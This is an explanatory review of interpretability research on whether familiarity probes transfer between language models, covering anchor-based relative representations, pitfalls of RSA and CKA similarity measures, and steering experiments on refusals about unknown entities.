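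Uneven stretching also changes the angles, and subtracting the average doesn't prevent this. Multiplying the second coordinate in A by ten reduces the angle between Lewandowski and the invented athlete from 127° to 23°. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about attention keys, the vectors that later tokens use to select earlier ones. Scaling preserves the angles between keys only if it is uniform, which the architecture does not require.

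There are remedies, each with a cost. *Relative Representations* (2024) proposes dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which removes uneven scaling along the coordinate axes but gives up exact invariance to rotation. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, argue that random anchors and cosines often fail on the lopsided geometry of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They learn the anchors and compare states with a whitened inner product. In its standard form this is

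(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(y) − μ)

where μ is the average state and Σ the covariance matrix. No shift or invertible linear map changes its value. But estimating Σ takes many more texts than the hidden state has dimensions. If one whitened Bielik-11B's 4,096 dimensions using only Brzezinka's 1,440 names (and the usual substitute for an inverse that doesn't exist), every pair of names would come out equally similar, and all information about familiarity would be gone.

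### How anchors stand in for a map

A linear probe on cosines is still a direction in the hidden space. If the probe gives anchor j the weight cⱼ, its score is

Σⱼ cⱼ cos(h, aⱼ) = (Σⱼ cⱼ aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖) · h/‖h‖

where h and aⱼ now stand for the hidden states of the example and the anchor. The term in the first brackets is a weighted sum of the anchors' states. Carrying the probe to model B means keeping the weights and putting in B's states for the same anchors. No regression is involved, but the anchors do the work of the map, and they limit it in a similar way. If they hardly differ in familiarity, no weighted sum of them will separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones well. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses a fixed pool of anchor prompts in the same spirit, to express directions for several kinds of behaviour in coordinates that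 model families share.

Moschella and colleagues tested whether separately trained models have similar angles by comparing two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01, which rose to 0.86 after conversion with 300 random anchors. They also trained text classifiers on one language model's relative representations and ran them on another's. When sorting questions by type, the classifiers scored 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 88 when run on the model they were trained on and 21 when run on another model without anchors. These tests covered only properties of the text, so they don't show whether the method works for familiarity, which is a property of the model.

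### Six models and 300 anchors

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether information about a model's own behaviour transfers too. For trivia they used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-4B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with two or four options from TruthfulQA, SciQ (school science) and MMLU (here, general knowledge), and recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. One kind of probe predicted the letter of the correct option, and another predicted the letter the model was about to choose.

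For each dataset, they drew 300 anchors at random from the training questions. They joined each question's hidden states from all layers into one vector, which has 131,072 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, and computed its angle to each anchor's vector. This gives 300 numbers per question without having to match layers between models. However, the layers are not rescaled before they are joined, so a layer whose states have ten times the norm contributes about a hundred times as much to the dot product. If states grow with depth, as they do in GPT-2, the late layers dominate, whereas familiarity probes tend to do best around two thirds of the way up. Angles from a single layer at the same relative depth in each model worked about as well in these experiments, so a familiarity test could use those instead.

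The next table gives the results for the correct option. The transfer column averages all 30 ordered pairs of different models, and retention compares that average with the target model's own anchored probe.

| Dataset | Models' accuracy | Own probe, raw states (AUROC) | Own probe, anchored (AUROC) | Transferred, anchored (AUROC) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, two options | 96% | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 100% |
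| MMLU, two options | 87% | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 69% | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |
| SciQ, four options | 91% | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 99% |
| MMLU, four options | 79% | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 97% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 55% | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 69% |

Reducing the hidden states to 300 angles barely lowers a probe's performance within its own model. The probes transfer to another model almost perfectly on SciQ and MMLU, but poorly on TruthfulQA. Probes for the letter the model was about to choose transfer better, scoring 0.970 or above on all six datasets.

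Llama-3.2-3B, where transferred probes average 0.464, explains only part of the drop on two-option TruthfulQA, although Bakker and Louizos attribute most of the drop to it. The other five targets average about 0.78, still well below 0.891.

Other tasks gave intermediate results. Probes that detect unsafe replies fell from 0.949 to 0.811 on BeaverTails prompts and from 0.875 to 0.816 on Toxic-chat prompts. In a separate group of four models, probes that use the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution to predict whether it will be correct fell from 0.818 to 0.752.

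### Two models with the same width and depth

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a raw probe from one can run on the other unchanged. Bakker and Louizos tried this in both directions, on all six trivia datasets and with both kinds of label. The raw probes averaged 0.480 on the other model, which is about chance, while the anchored probes averaged 0.940. For the correct option alone, the raw probes averaged 0.444 and the anchored probes 0.887.

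The raw score shows that two models with equal dimensions do not necessarily share a coordinate system. On its own, it could also mean that the models organise the questions in unrelated ways. The anchored score makes that very unlikely, because the probe scores highly on the same models and labels when it uses relations between questions instead of coordinates. In this case, most of the difference between the models was in their coordinates rather than in how they arrange the questions.

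The comparison is imperfect because the raw probes read one layer and the anchored probes read all of them. Within a model, raw probes on all layers do about as well as single-layer ones, so the extra layers probably don't explain the gap. The proper control would be an all-layer raw probe transferred between models.

Bakker and Louizos found further support for this conclusion in an experiment that didn't use labels to match the anchors. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and gave an algorithm only the angles among them in each of two models. The algorithm paired 20.7% of the anchors correctly, against 0.16% for random pairing. For models from different families, it paired 10.3% correctly on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. The arrangement of the anchors is therefore partly shared across families, and more so within them.

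### Readable in the target, but not by the transferred probe

In several cases a property was readable in the target model and the transferred probe still failed.

| Property | Target | Target's own anchored probe (AUROC) | Transferred probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solution will be correct | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.787 | 0.524 |
| Reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 |
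| Reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| Correct option (MMLU, all subjects) | Llama-3.2-1B, probe from the 70B model | 0.682 | 0.505 |

The BeaverTails rows are weak evidence because only 1.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. The mathematical result is much firmer because it rests on 500 problems. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token, may contribute to the poor transfer. The design doesn't prevent transfer in general, because trivia probes reached an average of 0.944 on the same model.

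Transfer between Llama models of different sizes also depended on direction. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was at chance.

These cases are the best evidence so far that two models can each have a good probe without sharing a representation. But a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent the property differently. Bakker and Louizos compute the angles without first subtracting the average state, so a shift or uneven stretching could also make a probe fail.

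### What the transferred trivia probe reads

We should be as cautious about the high scores as about the failures. Bakker and Louizos randomise the position of the correct option but use the same order for every model, so each question has the same correct letter for all of them. A transferred probe can predict that letter without measuring anything that differs between what the source and target models know.

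The transferred probe might read little more than the answer the target model is about to give. With two options, a score that only recorded the model's chosen letter would predict the correct letter with an AUROC roughly equal to the model's accuracy. That AUROC would be 0.96 on SciQ, 0.87 on MMLU and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.992, 0.959 and 0.725 for the transferred probes. On TruthfulQA, the probes barely improve on the model's own answer. If they mostly read that answer, it would also help explain why transfer performance follows the target's accuracy so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

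The probes for the chosen letter are better evidence of model-specific information. On two-option TruthfulQA, a score that perfectly tracked the correct letter would predict the models' choices at only about 0.69, but the transferred probes reach 0.970. They must be reading the target model's own choice, or errors the models share. Scoring only the questions where two models choose differently would separate these explanations.

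The study makes it more plausible that a familiarity probe would transfer through anchors, but does not test it. A model about to print a letter must represent that letter at the last token, but it need not represent a familiarity score there. Familiarity may also be a small part of the hidden state, while angles depend on the whole state.

### Choosing anchors for a familiarity test

Moschella and colleagues recommend drawing anchors from every class. For familiarity, that means including invented names and real names of every popularity level in each domain. One could take six real names from each popularity decile in each of Brzezinka's four domains, plus 15 invented names per domain. This gives 240 real and 60 invented anchors and leaves 1,140 of the 1,440 names for training and testing. The anchors should appear in the same question and language as the names under test.

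No test name should be an anchor. Its angle to itself would be zero in every model, which would identify the name and let a probe apply what it learned about that name in the source model. Anchors that closely resemble a test name cause a milder version of this problem. For example, the anchor "Roman Lewandowicz" could be close to Robert Lewandowski because of the spelling.

Anchors familiar to only one of the models are harder to handle. Suppose a minor Polish footballer is familiar to Bielik but not to Gemma-4, and the probe trained on Bielik gives him a positive weight. In Gemma-4 that weight applies to the state of an unfamiliar name, so it pulls the transferred direction the wrong way, even if both models represent familiarity identically. One could repeat the test with only world-famous and invented names as anchors. If the probe transferred with those but failed with the full range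 of names, the failure would more likely come from differences in which names are familiar to each model than from differences in how they represent familiarity. Choosing anchors by first testing which names are familiar to Gemma-4 would reintroduce labels from the target model.

The number of anchors seems to matter less. Bakker and Louizos varied it from 100 to 400 and found little change in transfer, except on two-option TruthfulQA, where 100 anchors did slightly better than 400 (0.759 against 0.727). When they moved safety probes to a new model and a new set of prompts at once, broadening coverage by mixing unlabelled anchors from both prompt sets made the two directions of transfer more equal but did not raise their average. Repeating a familiarity test with several random draws of anchor names would show how much the result depends on which names are used.

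## What does representational similarity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives one number for how closely the pattern of distances among names in one model follows the pattern in another. It compares all the names in a test set with each other, whereas the anchor method compares each name with a few hundred reference names. RSA needs neither a probe nor a fitted map.

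*Representational maps in the brain* describes the best-known application of RSA, in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human brain scans with recordings of single neurons in monkeys, both taken while the subjects looked at images of animate and inanimate objects.

### Four names and six distances

Suppose three small models, E, F and G, have the following hidden states for two famous names and two invented ones.

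| Name | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lewandowski | (2, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Warsaw | (2, −1) | (1, 3, 0) | (1, −2) |
| an invented athlete | (−2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| an invented city | (−2, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, −2) |

The first step of RSA is to compute the distance between every two names within each model. Four names give six pairs.

| Pair | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
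| Lewandowski, Warsaw | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Lewandowski, invented athlete | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lewandowski, invented city | 4.47 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| Warsaw, invented athlete | 4.47 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| Warsaw, invented city | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| invented athlete, invented city | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |

The second step is to correlate the columns, as Laakso and Cottrell did for their colour networks. The columns for E and F correlate at 1.00, although F has an extra coordinate and none of its vectors resembles E's. For Brzezinka's 1,200 real entities, each column would have 719,400 distances.

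The RSA correlation between E and G is −0.16, yet the familiarity coordinate separates famous from invented names perfectly in both. G's familiarity coordinate is half as large as E's, and its type coordinate, which separates people from places, is twice as large. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises. E emphasises fame, while G emphasises the difference between people and places. RSA is sensitive to that emphasis, but a linear probe isn't, because it can rescale each coordinate.

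The researcher also has to choose a distance. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) notes that Euclidean and correlation distances preserve different properties. The correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between the entries of two vectors, so it does not depend on how strong a pattern of activity is. For example, the states (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are 3.74 apart in Euclidean distance but have a correlation distance of 0. If a model responded to famous names with the same pattern as to obscure ones, only more strongly, correlation distances would not reflect the difference.

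### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues popularised in 2019, is the most common alternative. Let X hold one model's hidden states, with one row per name and one column per coordinate, and shift each column so that its average is zero. Let Y be the same for the other model. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent description is closer to RSA. Each model has a table of dot products between names, XXᵀ or YYᵀ, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

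CKA is 1.00 for models E and F and 0.47 for E and G. Like RSA with Euclidean distances, it is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale, but it is affected by uneven stretching. Canonical correlation analysis, an older measure, is unaffected by stretching too and would give E and G a perfect score. But without further restrictions, like whitening, it gives any two models a perfect score when there are fewer names than dimensions.

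### A similarity of 0.98 without shared familiarity

Suppose the hidden states of two models vary along 50 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1 across real entities. The models share 49 of these dimensions exactly. The 50th is familiarity, and its values in the two models are unrelated.

With many names, XᵀX divided by the number of names is a table with 50 ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √50. The same is true of YᵀY. The corresponding table for XᵀY has only 49 ones, because the familiarity dimensions do not correlate. So

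CKA = 49 / (√50 × √50) = 0.98

If the values are normally distributed, the squared distances in the two models also correlate at 0.98. Either figure would probably lead a researcher to conclude that the models had the same representation, even though they disagree completely about which real entities are familiar.

The example gives familiarity as much variance as any other dimension, which is generous. CKA weights each dimension by the square of its variance, so if familiarity had a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA would be 0.9998. Familiarity would need seven times their variance to lower CKA to 0.5. Adding invented names to the test set would increase the variance of familiarity, but it would also bring back the difference between famous and invented names, on which any two working probes agree.

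In the reverse case, the two models share only familiarity, and the other 49 dimensions are unrelated. CKA is then only 1/50, or 0.02, even though a familiarity probe could transfer from one model to the other without any loss.

Low RSA scores can be misleading in trained networks too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both compute a hard function (whether a sum is odd or even) look less similar to each other than each does to a network that computes only simple linear features. This happens because the simple features account for more of the variance in the representations, and so have more influence on the Euclidean distances that RSA compares. The paper also cites earlier warnings, including one from Dujmović and colleagues,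 that RSA may not reflect what two systems compute.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies linear networks, which can be analyzed exactly, as their weights drift among solutions that compute the same function. For some types of solution, the RSA correlation fluctuates unpredictably during this drift. It reliably reflects what the networks compute only if the type of solution permits just one table of similarities. RSA can also fail to detect changes in how similarly two systems respond. In simulations for *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022), researchers varied how similarly two artificial brain zones responded to a stimulus, but the zones' RSA scores stayed flat.

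### CKA as an average over tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain in general terms why the 49 dimensions outvote the 50th. Suppose z is a list of target values, one for each name, and each model gets the best linear readout of z under a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the two readouts are XXᵀz and YYᵀz, and their agreement is

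zᵀ XXᵀ YYᵀ z

Harvey and colleagues prove that linear CKA is this agreement averaged over random targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A target's values have the same variance for every name and are uncorrelated between names, so a typical target assigns the names arbitrary numbers. Familiarity is one of countless possible targets z and has no special weight in the average.

The difficulty remains with a stricter measure, the Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after the best rotation of one set of states onto the other. Harvey and colleagues show that if this distance is small, the average difference between the two models' readouts must also be small, but the difference for a single readout can still be large.

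The alternative is to fix z in advance, which Harvey and colleagues suggest for testing specific hypotheses. In the 49-dimension example, the agreement is 0 if z is the first model's own familiarity coordinate and perfect if z is any of the shared dimensions. As with probe scores, the comparison must be limited to names with the same label, so the label itself ("famous" or "invented") would be a poor choice of z.

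Researchers can also restrict RSA or CKA to the part of each space that predicts familiarity. This lowers CKA from 0.98 to 0 in the first 50-dimension example and raises it from 0.02 to 1 in the reversed example. If the restriction leaves a single direction in each model, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two probes' scores, so it has no advantage over correlating the scores directly. If several directions remain in each model, CKA can also detect familiarity information that the two models divide among directions differently.

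The directions should come from names outside the comparison and should not be chosen for their agreement across models. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which both representations can be projected freely and projecting everything to zero yields perfect agreement but no information.

### Agreement from other sources

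RSA and CKA scores can also be high because the models share uninteresting structure. Entity type is the most obvious confound in Brzezinka's data. Suppose two models separate his four equally large domains in the same way but otherwise have nothing in common. Within each domain, names vary along 50 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and this variation is unrelated between the models. The centres of any two domains are 10 units apart. Squared distances then average 100 within a domain and 200 between domains. The two models' squared distances correlate at about 0.65 across all pairs of names, but at 0 within any one domain.

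The most direct remedy is to compare within one domain. Another is to remove the confound by partial correlation. The researcher builds a third table T, which has a 0 for two names of the same domain and a 1 otherwise, and computes

r(A,B | T) = (r(A,B) − r(A,T) r(B,T)) / √((1 − r(A,T)²)(1 − r(B,T)²))

where r(A,B) is the correlation between the two models' tables. In the example each model's table correlates with T at 0.81, the product of the two correlations is 0.65, and nothing remains of the agreement between the models.

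The question template is partly confounded with entity type, since the question about cities is worded differently. Name length hardly helps a probe, but it needs its own distance table because names with the same number of tokens may lie closer together in every model. Partial correlation won't fully remove these confounds if they affect the distances nonlinearly, but comparing only names of the same type and length will.

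Popularity is harder to control for because it is closely related to familiarity. Two models can represent the same athletes as similar because both respond to fame. Controlling for popularity would remove that agreement, leaving only cases such as a lower-league player who happens to be familiar to both models. It seems best to report the result with and without this control. Agreement that remains after controlling for popularity would be stronger evidence of shared familiarity, but losing the agreement would not show that the models represent familiarity differently.

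### How high is a score with no relationship?

Two unrelated sets of hidden states usually have a CKA well above zero, because in a limited sample the dimensions of one model correlate slightly with those of the other by chance. Models of widths dₓ and d_y have dₓ × d_y such correlations, and CKA adds up their squares. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for unrelated states this sum grows as dₓd_y/(n − 1), where n is the number of items.

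If the states of Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B were pure noise, spread evenly over all 4,096 and 3,840 dimensions, their CKA on 1,440 names would be about 0.73. On the 300 real names of a single domain it would be 0.93, so comparing within one domain solves one problem but makes this one worse. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in far fewer dimensions, which lowers the baseline by an amount that is hard to predict. In the reversed 50-dimension example, CKA on 300 names would be about 0.16 if familiarity were shared and 0.14 if it were not.

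Shuffling gives the baseline for any particular pair of models. Gröger and colleagues assign one model's hidden states to the wrong items at random, recompute the similarity, and repeat this many times. If τ is the 95th percentile of the results and s the real score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.80 with a τ of 0.74 becomes 0.23. When researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, the shuffled scores have to go through the same selection, as in Brzezinka's runs with shuffled labels. An ordinary RSA correlation has an average of exactly zero under shuffling, but picking the best layers inflates it too.

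Shuffling all the names would not remove the confounds, because a correlation of 0.65 that comes entirely from the four domains is far above what shuffled names would produce. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped data need restricted shuffles. For Brzezinka's names, one could swap hidden states only between real entities of the same domain and popularity decile, which form groups of 30. The shuffled scores would then include any agreement from domain and decile, so the unshuffled score would exceed them only if the models also agreed about individual names.

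*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how much of a CKA score can come from training on meaningless targets. Rahbar trained small Pythia language models on 627 sentences while also training one layer's hidden states to resemble brain scans of people who had read the same sentences. In the smallest model, CKA with the brain data rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When he assigned the scans to the wrong sentences or replaced them with random numbers, training still raised CKA with the real brain data to 0.31. Across three model sizes, these meaningless targets reproduced 83 to 92% of the score.

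That share should not be applied to Bielik and Gemma-4, since nobody trained one to resemble the other, and Rahbar measured CKA on the sentences he had trained on. Another of his results is easier to generalise. He had compressed the scans to k dimensions, and the CKA between the real and shuffled scans was almost exactly k/n:

| Dimensions kept (k) | CKA of real and shuffled scans | k/627 |
|---|---|---|
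| 32 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 64 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 128 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 256 | 0.409 | 0.408 |

Rahbar says this rule is based on measurements and has not been proven, and it may depend on how the variance is spread over the dimensions. By this rule, compressing the hidden states for 300 athletes to 50 dimensions would give unrelated models a CKA of about 0.17.

The number of pairs can also make results look more certain than they are. In a separate experiment on 17 languages, Rahbar tested whether a direction taken from one language steered a model less well in more distant languages. The trend had a p-value of 0.0006 when he treated the 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent, but 0.155 when he treated the languages as the units. Brzezinka's 66 pairs of models come from twelve models in only four families, and his 719,400 distances among real entities come from only 1,200 names.

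An untrained baseline controls for similarity that comes from the prompts themselves, which a shuffled baseline does not. A network with random weights still tends to give similar hidden states to prompts that share tokens, so two untrained networks may have similar tables of distances. Laakso and Cottrell's input formats were already correlated before any training. For familiarity, the baseline would be the agreement between randomly initialised copies of Bielik and Gemma-4 on the same prompts. Only the trained models' agreement above that baseline could come from what they learned.

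### Do models converge on one geometry?

A shared representation of familiarity would be much more likely if all capable models arranged their inputs in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that the hidden states of language models and image models become more similar as the models become more capable, and suggested that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

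Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled baselines. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then correlated the similarity scores of 204 model pairs with the language models' ability. Calibrating the scores against the baselines lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance. Much of the apparent convergence had come from larger models being wider and deeper.

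The trend survived for measures based on neighbours. When Gröger and colleagues counted the nearest neighbours that two models share, much as Wolfram and Schein did, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

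*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, which takes n − 1 links for n items, and then counts the links that the two networks share. This overlap also remains after calibration and generally rises with model ability, so convergence does not seem to be limited to close neighbours.

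They then made both measures stricter by weighting each shared link or neighbour by

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how much disagreement is tolerated. As τ shrank from 1 to 0.0001, the similarity dropped and the trend with ability flattened out, at both scales. Some of this follows from the formula. At a τ of 0.0001, a difference of a tenth of a percent in length reduces the weight to almost nothing, so even a slightly noisy copy of the same model would score near zero. The results at moderate values of τ are more meaningful, and they point the same way as those of Gröger and colleagues.

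*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further with a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on similar statistics but denies that this shows a single underlying reality behind them. Some of the measured alignment could come from spurious correlations, and the paper calls for a criterion, probably based on tasks, for determining what a representation is about. It connects this with the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying whether a state represents one thing or either of two things that tend to trigger it. Familiarity probes raise the same problem, since a state that responds to both well-known names and ordinary spelling could represent either.

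The dispute has limited bearing on whether models share a familiarity direction. An exact match of all distances would guarantee a shared direction, but none of these researchers claims an exact match. An approximate match guarantees little, as the 49-dimension example shows, and the same is true of agreement on neighbours.

Familiarity might be an exception to convergence. Models that learn about the same world should all come to represent Warsaw as a city on a river. But how often the word "Warsaw" appears in a model's training text depends on that text, so Bielik and Gemma-4 have nothing in common to converge on except how famous things are in general.

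### RSA between language models on value questions

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applied RSA, CKA and probes to the same four language models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and two models tuned for Russian, a-vibe and T-lite. It introduced 224 short scenarios in which a model must choose between two defensible options, one more obedient or religious and the other more independent or secular. The study recorded the models' hidden states on 120 of the scenarios, mostly ones on which the models disagreed. The table gives averages over layers and the highest RSA at any layer.

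| Pair | Mean RSA | Highest RSA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, T-lite | 0.693 | 0.958 | 0.730 |
| Gemma, T-lite | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.705 |
| Gemma, Qwen3 | 0.630 | 0.899 | 0.701 |
| a-vibe, T-lite | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3, a-vibe | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, a-vibe | 0.024 | 0.085 | 0.107 |

The three high values may be largely due to the scenarios, which cover seven themes and four roles for the model. Two models that both distinguish questions about work from questions about family would score higher for that reason. Didenko and colleagues report no shuffled baseline for these scores. With 120 items, unrelated states spread evenly over just 13 dimensions would have a CKA of 0.10, so the scores for a-vibe could be no more than chance.

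Didenko and colleagues suggest that a-vibe differs from the other models because its developers replaced its tokenizer and had to retrain the layer that turns tokens into vectors. A different tokenizer cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma also has its own and still resembles Qwen3. A few coordinates with very large values in a-vibe could also dominate all the distances between its representations and produce the same result.

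Despite its low RSA scores, a-vibe's hidden states contain information about its choices. A probe on them predicted those choices with 78% accuracy on the scenarios about obedience and 72% on those about religion, compared with 55% and 52% for always guessing the more common choice. RSA also did not predict how well a direction from one model worked in another. Didenko and colleagues inserted Qwen3's value directions into the other two models of the same width, on scenarios where the models had chosen differently. In a-vibe, whose RSA with Qwen3 is 0.03, this reversed 5 of 8 choices about obedience and 4 of 9 about religion. In T-lite, whose RSA with Qwen3 is 0.69, it reversed 5 of 8 and 1 of 9. With so few scenarios, and with the layer selected for each pair, the difference between the two models may be chance.

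## Do the models use the readout in the same way?

A probe can read any information that a hidden state contains, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose two small models, J and K, have identical hidden states (f, g) halfway through the network, where f is familiarity and g is a tendency to decline, which is 0 for every name at this point. In J, a later layer subtracts f from g, and the model declines to answer if the result is above 1. K has no such layer. For an invented name with f = −2, g rises to 2 in J, which declines, and stays at 0 in K, which answers. The direction (1, 0) separates familiar from unfamiliar names equally well in both models, but familiarity affects whether the model answers only in J.

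We can see this difference by steering. If we add (−4, 0) to the state of a famous name with f = 2, J declines to answer and K answers as before. But steering only shows that a direction can change behaviour. The added vector may be much larger than any that occurs naturally, or it may affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

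### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran both kinds of test. They looked for familiarity directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b

For any given input, most of the activations aⱼ are zero. A direction dⱼ together with its activation is called a latent.

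They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each latent and entity type, they computed how much more often the latent was active on one group than on the other. They then ranked the latents by their smallest difference across the four entity types and kept the highest-ranked ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

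These latents don't seem to depend on invented spellings. On 283 real song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity latent was active for 53 to 76% of titles and the known-entity latent for 6 to 22%, depending on the model.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the models by adding a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They found the latents in the base models but steered the chat versions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question for all four entity types, while adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. When they instead altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. This result is stronger because it suggests that the model relies on the direction even when it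 isn't being steered.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering at the lower end of the published range of strengths. Refusals rose from 132 to 316 out of 400, a large effect but short of the near-total refusal in the original.

The effects were weaker in the other two models. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known-entity direction did not lower them. Ferrando and colleagues also measured later layers' attention to the name, which affects whether the model retrieves facts about it. The best unknown-entity latent reduced this attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents did in Gemma 2 2B, and more than all ten did in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect significantly exceeded that of only one random latent, though the second-best latent's exceeded nine. The same selection method can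 therefore find latents with rather different effects even within one model family.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka ran a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B with the well-known, obscure and invented athletes from his earlier dataset. His familiarity direction d is the average hidden state for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups, rescaled to length 1. He took it from layer 30, at a relative depth of about 0.64. While the model generated its answer, he replaced every hidden state at that layer with

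h + α · (‖h‖/√3840) · d

where α sets the strength and 3,840 is the width of the model. An α of 8 adds a vector about 13% as long as the hidden state, and an α of −24 subtracts one about 39% as long. Ferrando and colleagues had used vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. Brzezinka tried 13 strengths and collected 5,040 answers, including those for the control directions.

| Athletes | Share declined, no steering | Toward "familiar" (α = 8) | Toward "unfamiliar" (α = −24) |
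|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Real but obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

When steered toward "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist. Brzezinka repeated the two extremes with randomly sampled answers, and the refusal rates barely changed (0.98 and about 0.02).

As a control, Brzezinka added random directions of the same length. None of them produced a refusal in Polish. But at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random directions turned every answer into gibberish. The comparison therefore shows only that the familiarity direction is unusual in leaving the text intact, not that familiarity is the only property whose direction would change refusals. Brzezinka calls the control coarse for this reason.

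He also derived a refusal direction from layer 44, close to the output, by comparing the unfamiliar athletes that the model declined to describe with those it did describe. This direction is nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction, with a cosine of −0.14. Pushing away from refusal along it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing toward refusal had no effect on well-known athletes. The familiarity direction is therefore not just a refusal direction.

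Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones Gemma-4-12B would decline to describe (AUROC about 0.6). But steering along the familiarity direction completely controlled refusals in the same group, so a weak correlation between a readout and a behaviour is poor evidence that the readout doesn't influence the behaviour.

The experiment covers one model, one domain and 42 athletes per group, and the intervals are wide (0.14 to 0.39 for the initial 0.24). Brzezinka also computed the directions from the same athletes he tested them on. The familiarity direction classified athletes almost as well when he built it from some of them and tested it on the rest (AUROC 0.800, against 0.802 without the split), but he did not repeat the steering on held-out athletes.

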